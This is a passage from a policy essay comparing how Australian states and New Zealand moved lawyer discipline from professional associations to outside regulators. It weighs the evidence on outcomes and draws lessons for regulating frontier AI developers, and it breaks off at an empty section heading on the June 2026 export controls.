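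The Commission rejected the first option because even an improved system run by the associations would not look independent. It chose an ombudsman over a complaints commission because there were only about 2,000 complaints a year, most of them minor, and because a complaints commission would probably have to replace unpaid volunteers with salaried staff. A complaints commission would also concentrate power over lawyers, who sometimes act against the government, in a public authority that might not itself be fully accountable.

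An independent system could be expensive. California's cost more than US$40 million a year and employed 113 investigators and 55 prosecutors. In 1991 it received 76,858 complaints, investigated 8.4% of them, prosecuted 1.75% and disciplined 564 lawyers. A low rate of prosecution is therefore not in itself evidence that lawyers are protecting each other, because a regulator that the profession does not control may also prosecute very few complaints.

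The final recommendation left more work with the associations than the original third option had. The associations would continue to investigate most complaints. The ombudsman would receive every complaint, monitor how the associations handled it, and be able to take over any investigation. The ombudsman would also handle complaints about people involved in the disciplinary system.

New South Wales created a position for an outside official in 1994, but called it Legal Services Commissioner instead of ombudsman. Ball dated the start of co-regulation to this reform, although the associations had already used the word for the system that the reform replaced.

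### Queensland's long reliance on the Law Society

In Queensland, the Law Society kept control of complaints about solicitors for another decade. It had held statutory disciplinary powers since 1927. *Discipline of the Queensland Legal Profession* (Haller, 2006) recounts that in the first case under those powers, the disciplinary tribunal merely censured Robert McCowan, a well-connected solicitor, who continued to practise. By the time McCowan came before the tribunal again in 1930, clients had lost more than £20,000. A Supreme Court judge suggested taking away the society's powers, but the government instead adopted the society's own proposal for a fidelity fund.

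For most of the century, Queensland governments responded to scandals by giving the society more power. In 1985 the state added some outside scrutiny. It created a Lay Observer, a non-lawyer who could monitor the society's handling of complaints, and non-lawyers joined a new lower tribunal. But that tribunal sat in private and could not suspend solicitors or strike them off the roll.

In 1997 the Lay Observer became the Legal Ombudsman and gained the power to bring charges against solicitors, but the office had little capacity to use it. Until about 2001 its only support employee worked two days a week. The ombudsman's pay came from the society's funds, and the ombudsman thought this made the office look less independent.

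Critics attacked the society for failing to ensure that the fidelity fund fully compensated the clients of Harry Smith, a solicitor who had cost them A$6 million. In 1999 a series of articles in Brisbane's *Courier Mail* suggested that the society was struggling to manage the fund. To calm these concerns, the government gave the society further powers, but it continued to discuss wider reform.

### Baker Johnson and the 2004 Act

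The decisive scandal came in August 2002, when the *Courier Mail* published at least 16 articles in six days about the Brisbane law firm Baker Johnson. According to Haller and Green's *Solicitors' Swan Song?* (2007), clients accused the firm of overcharging and said that the Queensland Law Society had virtually ignored more than 100 complaints about it. One of the firm's partners later lost the right to practise.

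The society then asked Patrick Shanahan, a retired judge, to review its complaints process, and the government asked Jack Nimmo, the Legal Ombudsman, for a separate report. Both concluded in late 2002 that the society had handled complaints inadequately. Shanahan wanted to give the society more power, whereas Nimmo wanted an independent body to take over.

The reviewers' disagreement shows that evidence of failure is not enough to decide who should regulate. New powers might have helped if the society had lacked the means to act, but they would have changed little if it had lacked the will. It may also matter that the society chose one of the reviewers, while the other already held an outside oversight post.

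The society tried to keep its role. In early 2003 it put a retired senior police officer in charge of investigations and prosecutions and appointed four other new staff. Its spending on this work rose from A$311,360 to A$805,506 in a year. It also began to publicise lesser penalties. Previously it had told newspapers only when a solicitor lost the right to practise, temporarily or permanently, but in April 2003 it issued a press release about a A$3,000 fine.

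This did not persuade the government. In May 2003 the Attorney-General said that self-regulation by the society was over because the public had no confidence in lawyers judging lawyers. The society still hoped for a large role in the new system, but by November it was threatening to refuse to investigate complaints unless it could also prosecute.

The *Legal Profession Act 2004* transferred complaints and prosecutions to a new Legal Services Commissioner, who could still ask the society to investigate. The more serious cases, which a panel of two solicitors and a non-lawyer had usually decided, went to a Supreme Court judge advised by a lawyer and a non-lawyer. The society kept control of practising certificates and gained stronger powers over them.

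The Act also brought Queensland's barristers under statutory discipline for the first time. Before then, the Bar Association of Queensland relied largely on its rules for members, and membership was voluntary. In one case it suspended a member for a year after the barrister made offensive remarks about a judge and refused supervision, but the barrister could still practise. Haller learned that the association's tribunals heard only 10 matters between 1992 and 2002. There was no formal process for complaining about a barrister, so there are no comprehensive figures on how many people were dissatisfied. Similarly, a voluntary association of AI developers could expel a company but could not stop it from training or releasing a model.

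### Did the threat of losing power make the society stricter?

Haller and Green examined 533 disciplinary cases against Queensland solicitors between 1930 and June 2005. They wanted to know whether political pressure had changed the law society's behaviour in its last five years as prosecutor. The table, calculated from their figures, compares those years with the three previous periods. A single case could include several kinds of charge.

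| | 1986–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 | 2001–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases heard | 57 | 70 | 60 | 83 |
| Cases with a trust account charge | 49% | 33% | 67% | 39% |
| Cases with a quality-of-service charge | 9% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Cases with at least one charge proved or admitted | 86% | 87.1% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Strike-offs as a share of penalties | 40.8% | 23.4% | 29.3% | 38.6% |

The society appears to have become much stricter in 2001–05. It brought more cases, won all of them and paid more attention to incompetence and neglect. Haller and Green concluded that it had pursued prosecutions more vigorously and had belatedly acted on poor service, as parliament wanted. The extra money and staff support this conclusion. So does the society's greater readiness to appeal against lenient penalties, which it never did in the first half of the 1990s but began doing in the second half.

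Data from earlier periods weaken some of this evidence. The fall in trust account charges, from 67% to 39% of cases, mostly reversed an unusual peak in the late 1990s, when several large thefts came to light. Strike-offs made up a slightly larger share of penalties in 1986–90 than in the society's final years. The success rate had reached 96.7% before the Baker Johnson scandal, so it had little room to improve.

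The tribunal heard 50 of the 83 cases before May 2003, when the new investigations team had barely started work, so that team cannot explain the society's perfect record in most of those cases. The broader threat began earlier, when the government published reform proposals in 1998 and 1999, so it is hard to say when pressure began to affect the society.

The increase in strike-offs is particularly weak evidence about the society, because the tribunal chose the penalties. The tribunal's solicitor members were unpaid volunteers and its non-lawyers received a small honorarium, so they had much less to lose from reform than the society did. The society could influence the tribunal's decisions by preparing stronger cases or threatening to appeal, but the figures do not show how much difference this made.

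The growth in service charges is stronger evidence of change, because their share of cases had never been close to 36% before. But another possible cause is a 1997 law that expanded the definition of unprofessional conduct to include serious neglect, undue delay and excessive fees. Cases under the new definition would have taken time to reach the tribunal. Earlier attempts to broaden the definition had changed little, so the 1997 law may have had an effect only because the society was now under pressure to use it.

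Events in New South Wales give the pressure theory some further support. Both associations there introduced mediation after 1991, and the Law Society also recruited staff and drew up a procedure for investigations. The NSW Law Reform Commission thought these changes were partly a response to its own inquiry.

The evidence suggests that the threat of losing power made the Queensland society spend more, publicise more and probably prosecute a wider range of misconduct. It does not establish that the threat led to harsher penalties. Haller was cautious about the society's motives, because it had faced outside scrutiny for so long that it was hard to know what it would have done without it.

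One theory in that work is that professions use discipline to protect their reputations. If so, a law society would favour penalties that visibly expel wrongdoers, and would publicise them. The press releases of 2003 fit this theory, although several announced fines and suspensions, which left the solicitors in the profession. The motive matters because a society concerned with its reputation has reason to spend money on public prosecutions before improving its private replies to ordinary complainants. AI developers that feared legislation might similarly improve the safety work that outsiders can see more than the rest.

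### What the prosecuted cases leave out

The Queensland figures describe only a small fraction of complaints. During the 1990s, 1.7% of complaints about solicitors led to a formal hearing, and Haller and Green found very little information about what happened to the rest. California's independent system prosecuted almost the same proportion, 1.75%, in 1991, although the two systems may have counted complaints differently. The important question is whether the society chose the right cases, and the best evidence would be its files on the complaints it dropped.

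This makes the perfect success rate hard to interpret. The society may have prepared its cases well, or solicitors may have become more willing to admit misconduct. It may also have prosecuted only when almost certain to win. The society may have been especially cautious with cases about poor service. It proved 90% of its service charges over the whole period, but it may have dropped the harder ones before they reached the tribunal.

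The decline in repeat offenders is ambiguous for a similar reason. Solicitors who had already been before the tribunal accounted for 26% of cases in 1991–95 and 19% in 2001–05, which Haller and Green took as a sign that discipline was deterring misconduct. But the society decided whom to prosecute a second time, and a solicitor who had been struck off could not return to practice and offend again.

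Sole practitioners were also overrepresented in the cases. Among the 196 cases in which the solicitor was still practising and the type of practice was known, 56.6% involved sole practitioners, who made up about a fifth of the state's solicitors in private practice in the 1990s. Employed solicitors accounted for 9.2% of the cases but at least 40% of solicitors in private practice. Partners appeared in the cases roughly in proportion to their numbers.

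This pattern could reflect bias, because a society might find it easier to prosecute someone without influential colleagues. It could also reflect exposure to complaints. Sole practitioners have no partner to notice a mistake, and they may do more work for individuals, who are more likely than large companies to complain to a regulator. A third explanation, from Haller and Green, is that the records gave a solicitor's position at the time of the hearing, so a partner who left a firm after the misconduct and set up alone would count as a sole practitioner. Many solicitors changed their position before a hearing, and by the late 1990s 43% of those with a recorded status were no longer practising.

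The New South Wales files offer some support for the exposure explanation, because they show who attracted complaints before the Law Society decided what to do about them. Sole practitioners and firms with fewer than four principals drew 119 of the 140 complaints for which the NSW Law Reform Commission recorded practice size. The Commission did not say what share of solicitors worked in such practices, so even these figures cannot show how much more likely those solicitors were to face a complaint.

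## Did discipline improve once outside bodies took part?

Outside bodies cut a large backlog of complaints in Queensland and published more about how they handled complaints, but there is little evidence that they punished a larger share of misconduct. The best evidence that lawyers behaved better comes from a New South Wales scheme in which law firms assessed themselves under the Legal Services Commissioner's supervision. The new regulators often lacked powers they needed, courts and tribunals found fault with some of their cases, and in November 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an independent audit of complaint files in Western Australia.

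Two overseas scholars, Rhode and Woolley (2012), wrote in *Comparative Perspectives on Lawyer Regulation* that Australia and England had begun to correct failures that persisted in the United States and Canada. Their argument is mainly about structure. No occupation can be disinterested about its own status and income, however well-meaning its members, and Australian reformers had made lawyers share authority with non-lawyers and answer to them. That is a reason to expect better discipline, but the results also depended on the new officials' powers.

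### The New South Wales Commissioner's missing powers

In March 2000, six years after New South Wales created its Commissioner, the Attorney General asked for another review of how the state dealt with complaints about lawyers. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *Complaints against lawyers* (2001), an interim report, made more than two dozen recommendations. Several would have given the Commissioner powers that the 1994 reform left out.

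Some gaps concerned evidence. The Commissioner could not search a lawyer's office and seize documents without notice, and the Law Reform Commission recommended allowing this with a search warrant. Solicitors also had a right, called a lien, to keep a client's file until the client paid the bill, so a client who suspected overcharging might be unable to see the papers needed to decide whether to complain. The Law Reform Commission proposed that regulators should be able to demand the file and let the client read it at their offices.

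Other gaps made it hard to act on what an investigation found. An investigator who found further misconduct had to start a separate complaint and investigation. A regulator needed the lawyer's consent to issue a reprimand for unsatisfactory professional conduct, so a lawyer who refused could in effect force the regulator to choose between a tribunal hearing and no penalty. Lawyers had also challenged disciplinary procedure in the courts, so the Law Reform Commission wanted a rule that a formal defect would invalidate a case only if it caused substantial injustice that the court or tribunal could not remedy.

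At least one weakness of the old system had survived. Regulators could still dismiss a complaint because of the lawyer's good record, a power that the Law Society had once used even for solicitors who had earlier complaints against them. The Law Reform Commission proposed keeping the power but requiring regulators to consider all the circumstances and record their decision.

The 1994 reform gave an outside official oversight of the disciplinary process but left parts of it unchanged. The Uniform Law later let regulators in the state reprimand or fine lawyers for the less serious grade of wrongdoing. Because the powers came in stages, comparing the years just before and after 1994 would test only an early, incomplete version of outside regulation.

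### Queensland's smaller backlog and limited powers

Queensland's Legal Services Commission inherited more than 1,000 complaints when it opened in 2004. It had reduced the number to 470 by mid-2006, and the level then stayed about the same, according to *Spanking with wet lettuce* (2013), an article about the Commission's annual report in the satirical legal journal Justinian. Law societies had often been slow to handle complaints, so this counts in the Commission's favour. However, an agency can clear a backlog by investigating well or by dismissing complaints quickly, and the totals do not show which the Commission did.

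In the 2013 report, John Briton, then the Commissioner, asked for the power to compel lawyers to answer questions and produce documents whenever there were reasonable grounds to suspect improper conduct. In one case, a Family Court judge had complained that a solicitor tried to deceive the court and the other party about a client's finances. Because of client confidentiality, the Commission could not make the solicitor answer without the client's consent. The client, who might have gained from the alleged deception, had not given it.

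Overcharging raised a similar difficulty. A firm that overcharged one client had probably overcharged others, but after proving one complaint the Legal Services Commission had trouble investigating the firm more widely. It oversaw refunds to 203 clients of 34 firms, although Briton suspected that many more people were owed money. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Commissioner may open an investigation without a complaint, so the obstacle seems to have been a lack of evidence more than a lack of authority. The guidelines partly make up for this by offering leniency to lawyers who volunteer evidence the Commission does not have.

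An AI regulator could face the same obstacle. It might have clear authority to investigate a developer but be unable to see test results or customer records that the developer treats as confidential. The statute would have to specify when the regulator's demands override that confidentiality.

Queensland's Commissioner can now at least seek a penalty when lawyers do not respond to an investigation. In August 2026, *‘Too hard basket’* (Neilson 2026) reported a A$10,000 fine for a lawyer who had ignored repeated notices about her firm's alleged failures over tax, superannuation and trust accounts. She cited physical and mental health problems. A fine comes late, however, and does not itself produce the missing answers. In the Legal Services Commission's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the current Commissioner, Megan Mahon, wrote that too many lawyers under investigation were impossible to contact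 or missed deadlines, often turning a manageable complaint into a more serious one.

Mahon also described a gap much like the one in New South Wales in 2001. After an investigation, the Queensland Commissioner can only dismiss the matter or start disciplinary proceedings, whereas regulators in some other states can decide less serious cases themselves. More of Queensland's cases therefore have to go through formal proceedings. The state's tribunal has many other demands on its time and has been slow to finish them.

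Under the guidelines, the Commissioner prosecutes only if there is a reasonable likelihood that a disciplinary body will find against the lawyer and prosecution is in the public interest. An apology, a repayment or a promise to take further training can count against prosecution. Once the lawyer has put things right, the Commissioner may dismiss a complaint that was probably true. It then appears in the statistics as a dismissal, just like a complaint with no substance.

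### Confusion over who should investigate

After the reforms, someone also had to decide which body should handle each complaint. Justinian's *Double the trouble* (2012) asked regulators in the eastern states how they chose the complaints they sent to lawyers' associations. The Victorian Commissioner's office replied that it had no formal process. In New South Wales, an assistant commissioner read each complaint and decided who was best placed to deal with it, and an association could send back a complaint it had been given. Regulators referred from about a fifth to a half of complaints, depending on the state.

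In Victoria and Queensland, the association investigated and made a recommendation, and the Commissioner then went over the matter again. Briton called this an "incredible amount of double handling". In 2012 he estimated that Queensland could save A$400,000 a year by ending referrals to the Queensland Law Society, and could also earn A$800,000 more in interest. A year later he put the saving at A$740,000 a year, about 15% of his budget. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they changed considerably and Briton wanted the work for his own office. The Attorney-General at the time dismissed his proposals as "empire building".

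The society had agreed in 2011 to give up investigations, but a newly elected council withdrew from the deal in 2012. The society's president, John de Groot, said that self-regulation distinguished it from a trade union. The Commission did not start investigating all complaints about solicitors until 2015. For several years, a change that the Commissioner considered urgent depended on the consent of the association that would lose the work. A statute that divided AI investigations between a developers' association and a public body could avoid this dependence by stating which cases each would take and letting the public body change the division.

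In New South Wales, the Commissioner's office handled just over two-thirds of complaints but brought few prosecutions. *Justinian* searched AustLII, a free database of Australian court decisions, and found that the Commissioner brought 5 tribunal cases in 2010–11 and 1 the year before, while the Law Society, the lawyers' association, brought 38 and 21. The database may not include every case, and the gap is partly because the Commissioner tended to keep consumer disputes and refer disciplinary matters. But more than 15 years after the reform, the Law Society was still bringing most of the prosecutions, so any improvement the Commissioner made in serious cases must have come largely through supervising it.

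### Did more complaints reach a hearing?

The available figures do not show that outside regulators sent a larger share of complaints to a hearing than law societies did. A larger share might have been expected if the societies had been shielding their members.

| Who chose the cases | Place and period | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Society | New South Wales, early 1991 | Sampled complaints sent to a hearing | 4% |
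| Law Society | Queensland, 1990s | Complaints that led to a formal hearing | 1.7% |
| Independent state system | California, 1991 | Complaints prosecuted | 1.75% |
| Commissioner | Victoria, about 2011 | Complaints that reached the tribunal | Under 1% |
| Law Society, supervised by the Commissioner | New South Wales, 2024–25 | Completed matters that went to the tribunal | 1.5% |

The most surprising figure comes from Victoria, where the Commissioner, a regulator outside the profession, thought that about 10% of complaints would probably lead to a guilty finding, yet fewer than 1% reached the tribunal. Some of the other lawyers may have apologised or compensated their clients, and some cases may have been too minor to justify the expense.

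Outcomes in New South Wales also appear to have changed little. The Law Society of New South Wales closed about two-thirds of the matters that ended in 2024–25, roughly the share it dismissed in the 1991 sample. One would expect a larger share to end in a penalty now, because the society now receives mostly disciplinary matters. However, it can also make some findings itself now, so fewer cases need a hearing.

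These rates are weak evidence of whether regulators chose the right cases. A regulator that encouraged more people to complain would receive more weak complaints, and its prosecution rate would fall even if it handled every serious case better than before.

### What the latest figures can and cannot show

Complaints in New South Wales have risen since 2019–20 and reached 2,960 in 2023–24, according to the Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner. That is about one for every 15 solicitors. In Queensland, QLS Proctor's *LSC enquiries up by 70 per cent* reported 4,123 enquiries to the Legal Services Commission in 2024–25, or about one for every four of the 16,188 practising solicitors counted in the Queensland Law Society's *Annual Report 2024-25*. These rates don't show that misconduct is more common in Queensland, because the Queensland figure is for enquiries, not complaints.

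Queensland's numbers also changed because the Commission changed its procedure. Before July 2024, people usually began by lodging a complaint, and the Commission had to formally dismiss any outside its powers. Now they begin with an online enquiry. Staff contact them, direct some to other agencies, and send a complaint form link to those who need it or want to go ahead. Formal complaints and summary dismissals both fell as a result. People with hopeless complaints probably find out sooner, which is better service. But fewer dismissals does not mean that the Commission upheld more complaints or that lawyers behaved better.

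The Commission answered 95% of enquiries within 14 days, but a case that goes on to the tribunal can still take years. Staff also settle small problems informally, for example by asking a lawyer to send overdue documents. The Law Society of New South Wales drew criticism in the 1990s for closing complaints once a solicitor had done what the client wanted. Queensland's practice is easier to defend because it is meant for minor matters that raise no concern about conduct, and the client can still make a formal complaint. It would become a problem if staff overlooked a lawyer who kept causing the same delay.

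Victoria's regulator also reports that it is resolving consumer complaints earlier and that complaints are becoming more complex. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes a pilot survey of how well the regulator's systems and communications meet people's needs. The 1992 New South Wales inquiry wanted to ask complainants similar questions but abandoned the attempt. A survey can show whether people understood a decision and how the regulator treated them, but not whether the decision was right.

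South Australia's Legal Profession Conduct Commissioner is less optimistic about what discipline can achieve. The Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) calls disciplining individual lawyers a "blunt tool" that often seems not to work on the small group who attract most of the complaints. If that is right, an independent regulator could handle every case fairly and still receive complaints about the same lawyers each year.

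### Why there is no clean before-and-after comparison

The standard lawyers had to meet changed along with the regulator. Queensland's traditional test of professional misconduct was what other lawyers of good repute would think of the conduct. The *Legal Profession Act 2007* added the public's expectations to the test. In the Legal Services Commission's view, the wider test can cover honest mistakes and poor service that would not previously have counted as unprofessional. A rise in findings against lawyers could therefore mean that regulators worked harder, that lawyers behaved worse or that the law covered more kinds of conduct.

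Complaint totals also depend on publicity, and the 1992 poll found that most adults in New South Wales did not know where to complain. A new commissioner with a public telephone number and a simple online form might receive more complaints because people trusted the office more. A fall in complaints could mean that lawyers were doing better work or that clients had given up on complaining.

We also can't tell from Queensland's totals which change had which effect. The 2004 reform changed who handled complaints, who prosecuted and who heard the serious cases all at once, shortly after the Law Society had sharply increased its spending on discipline. The ACT and the Northern Territory, where law societies still investigate, make a poor control group because their professions are so small that a few extra cases can greatly change the rates.

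In 2007, Haller and Green could report more about discipline than Haller had in 2001, partly because the new Commissioner had begun to publish further information. Outside regulation made the system easier to study, but the records for earlier years were still not as good.

### Law firms that assessed themselves

A New South Wales study came closer to measuring lawyers' conduct. In 2001 the state became the first place in the world to let law practices become ordinary companies, with no limits on who could own shares. Outside investors might press lawyers to put profit first, so the law required each incorporated practice to have a lawyer as a director with general responsibility for its management. The practice also had to maintain "appropriate management systems" for meeting its professional duties.

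The law did not define those systems. The Commissioner's office, which was responsible for carrying out the requirement, asked each firm to assess its own systems and report the results. The assessments covered areas such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and the supervision of staff. Steve Mark, then the Commissioner, explained the approach in the Law Society of Scotland's *Been there done that*. Firms designed their own systems, and if a firm's assessment revealed a problem, Mark talked to the firm about fixing it. He could also audit firms and discipline the lawyers in them.

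Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010), in *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, used the Commissioner's data to test whether this worked, as measured by the rate of complaints to the Commissioner about lawyers in incorporated practices. They considered whether self-assessment would lead firms to build habits and procedures that prevented misconduct, or become a box-ticking exercise that replaced professional judgement.

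The researchers found that requiring firms to assess their own systems led to a large and statistically significant drop in complaints. However, firms that claimed to have put more of those systems in place did not have fewer complaints than firms that claimed less.

This combination has several possible explanations. The exercise may have helped because it made partners discuss problems they had been ignoring, whatever score they then gave themselves. Careful firms may also have rated themselves too low and careless ones too high, in which case good systems could matter a great deal without the ratings reflecting it. Or something else may have reduced complaints at about the same time.

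Selection is one possible explanation for the fall in complaints, since firms chose whether to incorporate, and those that did may have been better organised or more ambitious than the rest. Comparing a firm's complaints before and after its assessment controls for constant differences between firms, but not for changes that came with incorporation, such as a new manager or a different mix of clients. A statewide decline in complaints could also be mistaken for an effect of the scheme unless similar firms outside it showed no such decline.

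Clients may also have become less likely to complain to the Commissioner, even if lawyers made as many mistakes as before. A firm with better systems might answer an angry client sooner and reduce the bill. This helps both the client and the firm, but the Commissioner might never learn about misconduct that affected other clients. Complaints also miss wrongs that clients do not notice or that benefit them, such as deceiving a court.

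Gordon and Mark had a stake in the result because they worked for the office that ran the scheme, and Mark headed that office. Parker, an academic at Melbourne Law School, led the research with a university grant and was not a paid consultant to the regulator. The researchers also reported that the ratings made no difference, which was awkward for the regulator that collected them. They called their evaluation preliminary but concluded that the scheme had a "dramatic and positive impact".

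The study tests self-assessment under outside supervision. The firms examined their own procedures, but an official outside the profession received the reports, could check them and kept the power to discipline. The finding gives some support to requiring AI developers to assess their safety systems and report to a public body that can audit them. It does not support treating a developer's own score as evidence that its models are safe. Complaints, which the study used as its measure, would also work poorly for AI, because users can complain about a model's bad answers but may never see weak security or a dangerous capability.

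### Mistakes by outside regulators

An outside regulator can wrong the lawyers it investigates as well as the clients it is meant to protect. In 2026 a Queensland tribunal ordered the state's Commissioner to pay a lawyer's costs after a disciplinary action that Neilson (2026) described as factually incorrect in *Legal body to pay up for factually incorrect disciplinary action*. The indemnity costs order covered the original proceedings and much of the later review. Such orders generally cover more of a party's actual legal expenses than ordinary costs orders do.

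In Victoria, a solicitor spent three years fighting findings of professional misconduct and eventually won. Neilson (2026) reports in *Victorian lawyer’s costs appeal, ‘conspiracy theory’ tossed out of court* that the tribunal was at fault. The Commissioner first planned to prosecute the case again but gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023. The solicitor was also criticised for pursuing a baseless claim that the Commissioner had conspired against her.

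In 2024 the Supreme Court held that Western Australia's Legal Practice Board had misunderstood its powers when it appointed an auditor to examine a compensation firm. The board had done so after a complaint that a legal assistant was posing as a lawyer (Neilson 2024, *Legal Practice Board wrong to investigate compensation firm, court finds*).

A parliamentary committee announced an inquiry into the board in August 2025. *WA's legal watchdog faces historic inquiry amid mounting criticism* (Robbie, 2025) reports that the inquiry followed a Law Society survey in which many lawyers complained about how the board operated. The Legal Practice Board (2025) welcomed the inquiry and said it supported parliamentary oversight. Several lawyers' organisations then told the committee about long delays in issuing practising certificates, and some questioned the board's spending. Lawyers Weekly's *Major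 bodies question huge spending by Legal Practice Board* reports that one coalition said it was passing on concerns without claiming they had merit.

In November 2026 the committee made 60 recommendations in its report, including an independent audit of the board's complaint and investigation files. Many lawyers had asked to give evidence in confidence because they feared retribution. *‘Serious alarm bells’ at WA legal regulator, inquiry finds* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the committee was concerned about a "culture of fear" in parts of the profession. But the committee received no evidence that the board had punished any witness for speaking to the inquiry.

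These criticisms need careful reading because many came from lawyers the board regulates, who may distrust it for being strict rather than for being slow or unfair. The Law Society that ran the survey also represents the lawyers who answered it. Frontier AI developers could campaign against a regulator in the same way, with far more money. However, the committee also noted a loss of confidence among consumers of legal services, who have no obvious reason to want weaker discipline.

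The Ombudsman had already investigated how the state's complaints committee did its work, and Ombudsman Western Australia's *A report on giving effect to the recommendations* (2022) followed up on the recommended changes. Four years after that report, parliament's committee still wanted someone to review the files.

The inquiry heard an allegation that the board was biased against lawyers in small firms. Sole practitioners were also overrepresented among the lawyers the Queensland Law Society chose to prosecute, so the pattern, if it exists, is not unique to regulation by an association. An audit could test the allegation by comparing how the board treated similar complaints about small and large firms. The New South Wales inquiry of 1992 learned most from files the Law Society had closed, and the Western Australian auditors would likewise need to see the complaints that led to no action.

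## Does independence from government justify a role for the regulated?

Lawyers' independence from government is a good reason to protect their regulator from ministers, but it does not by itself justify letting lawyers discipline one another. Courts, secure appointments and funding that ministers do not control can protect that independence without giving lawyers' associations disciplinary power. The case for self-discipline is weaker still for AI developers, who have no duty to defend citizens against the state. However, a government could misuse AI regulation for political ends. In June 2026 the US government's use of export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models, and some critics suspected the government of punishing a company it disliked.

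### The argument from lawyers' independence

Lawyers defend people whom the state prosecutes, and sue the government on behalf of others. A regulator appointed by ministers could punish lawyers for this work, or make them too cautious to do it well. On this argument, the profession should keep a role in regulating itself.

Ball supported this conclusion in 2025 by quoting Susan Kiefel, who as Chief Justice of Australia told a 2017 International Bar Association conference that self-regulating professional associations were "essential to the independence of lawyers". Ball made the more modest claim that a complete lack of self-regulation increases the risk that regulators "could possibly end up serving the state", and said that the shared system in New South Wales gives the profession enough of a role. Ball also cited a 2016 International Bar Association report that treats "effective independent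 regulation of the profession" as a sign of lawyers' independence, but a regulator outside the profession could also fit that description.

Paul de Jersey, then Chief Justice of Queensland, made a similar objection to the proposed national scheme for lawyers. Survive Law (2013), a legal blog, quotes him as saying he could not see how the profession would stay independent if "effectively governed by a body appointed by executive government". But executive governments also appoint Australia's judges. Judges can still rule against ministers because they have secure tenure and ministers cannot tell them how to decide a case.

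The first two steps of the argument are plausible, but they show only that ministers should not control discipline, not that lawyers should. An association's statutory powers are also weak protection against a hostile government, which may be able to persuade parliament to remove them, as Queensland's government did in 2004 for other reasons. Most complaints about lawyers concern matters such as delay, poor work or missing money, in which the state has no particular interest. A few politically sensitive cases could justify extra protection, such as a quick hearing before a judge, but this would not require giving an association control over the rest.

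### New Zealand's proposal for a separate regulator

The New Zealand Law Society both represents lawyers and regulates them. In 2018, reports that young lawyers had been sexually harassed raised doubts about how well it regulated them, and it later commissioned an independent review. The review's report, *Regulating Lawyers in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2023), recommended a new regulator, and all three reviewers agreed.

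The reviewers answered the independence argument partly by listing the powers that ministers already had. The Minister of Justice approves lawyers' practising fees, can amend their practice rules directly and appoints the officer who reviews decisions on complaints. The reviewers therefore thought that letting the minister appoint the new regulator's board would change little. The list shows that self-regulation had never excluded ministers, but a government that wanted to intimidate lawyers would still gain another way to do it. The safeguards are thus the more important part of the reviewers' answer.

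Under the proposal, ministers could not direct the regulator or issue policy statements to it, and a levy on lawyers would fund it. Its board would have four lawyers and four members of the public, and one of the public members would chair it and hold a casting vote. A panel nominated by consumer groups and lawyers' organisations would recommend candidates. The minister could reject the panel's advice only for good reason, and would have to publish that reason.

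These safeguards are incomplete. A minister willing to face criticism could publish a weak reason. Board members would serve terms of up to four years, for a maximum of ten years in all, so a member hoping for another term might avoid offending the minister. A single, longer term would reduce that temptation.

The reviewers also thought that separation could let the Law Society advocate more freely for lawyers and the community, because it would no longer have to balance advocacy against its duties as a regulator. They found several signs that the two roles conflicted. The practising fee fell by 9% in real terms between 2010 and 2022 despite long delays in handling complaints. A former president told them the complaints service was underfunded because the people setting the fee had an interest in keeping it low. The society's elected board had also overruled 2 of the 25 decisions its complaints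 committees had made since 2015 to name a lawyer publicly. The reviewers accepted that no single example was conclusive.

Of the 1,308 people who answered the review's survey, most of them lawyers, 44% favoured an independent regulator and 45% opposed one. In August 2023 the Law Society agreed in principle to stop regulating lawyers, according to RNZ's *Call for independent watchdog to investigate complaints against lawyers* (2023). Its president, Frazer Barton, insisted that the new body be independent of both the government and the profession. A lawyers' association could evidently take the threat from government seriously without concluding that it had to discipline lawyers itself.

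### Expertise, cost and the practitioners' dissent

Some opponents in New Zealand made two further arguments. One was that an outside regulator would understand legal work too poorly to judge it. The reviewers replied that the regulator could employ people with legal training and seek outside advice on technical questions, as the country's Health and Disability Commissioner does when handling complaints about health professionals. They added that they had found no widespread concern about the quality of decisions when they spoke to overseas regulators, although regulators may not be neutral on that question.

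The other argument was that a new body would cost more, partly because volunteers do much of the current work. Sapere Research Group, a consultancy hired by the reviewers, estimated that an independent regulator would save NZ$42 million over 20 years. However, most of the savings would come from simpler complaint handling, such as letting staff dismiss hopeless complaints early. A reformed law society could make many of the same changes, so cost is not a strong argument for either side.

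Warren Pyke, a barrister and former vice-president of the Law Society, defended the existing system. In *The NZLS Review Report*, Pyke (2023) saw no evidence that the society's role in representing lawyers had compromised its regulation of them, and blamed underfunding on poor management. As president of a district law society, Pyke had raised the annual levy and still won re-election. But the national society had acknowledged that fees had been too low for some time, and one district's experience is not enough to discount that.

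Pyke also pointed out that the Health and Disability Commissioner, the reviewers' model, had reportedly investigated 40% of complaints in 2001 but only 4% in 2019. The fall might reflect neglect or better sorting of minor complaints. Pyke argued more persuasively that no regulator is fully insulated from politics. Partly for that reason, Pyke wanted judges to keep control of urgent suspensions. Having to persuade a court restrains whoever brings the case, which protects lawyers from a vindictive association as well as a vindictive government, whether or not lawyers run the rest of the system.

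### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers do not protect citizens from the state in the way lawyers do. A lawyer owes duties to a particular client, whereas a developer sells a product, often to the government. The closest parallel came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal may have protected citizens, but they were not Anthropic's clients and could not have stopped the company from reversing it. A law would protect people from surveillance more reliably than a developer's freedom from regulation would.

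A free-speech argument may also apply. It is unclear whether US law treats model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include protections for speech anyway. This supports limiting the regulator's power, but a regulator with limited power can still be completely independent of developers.

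Developers have a better claim to take part because they know their own models. The cost argument is weaker than it is for lawyers, because there are only a few frontier developers and overseeing them is affordable without volunteers.

The danger of political misuse carries over most directly to frontier AI. An agency that can block a model can cost its developer a lot of money. Ministers could use that power to extract concessions unrelated to safety, or to help a favoured company by delaying its rival. The public would lose too, because decisions about dangerous models would depend on a company's political connections.

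### The June 2026 export controls

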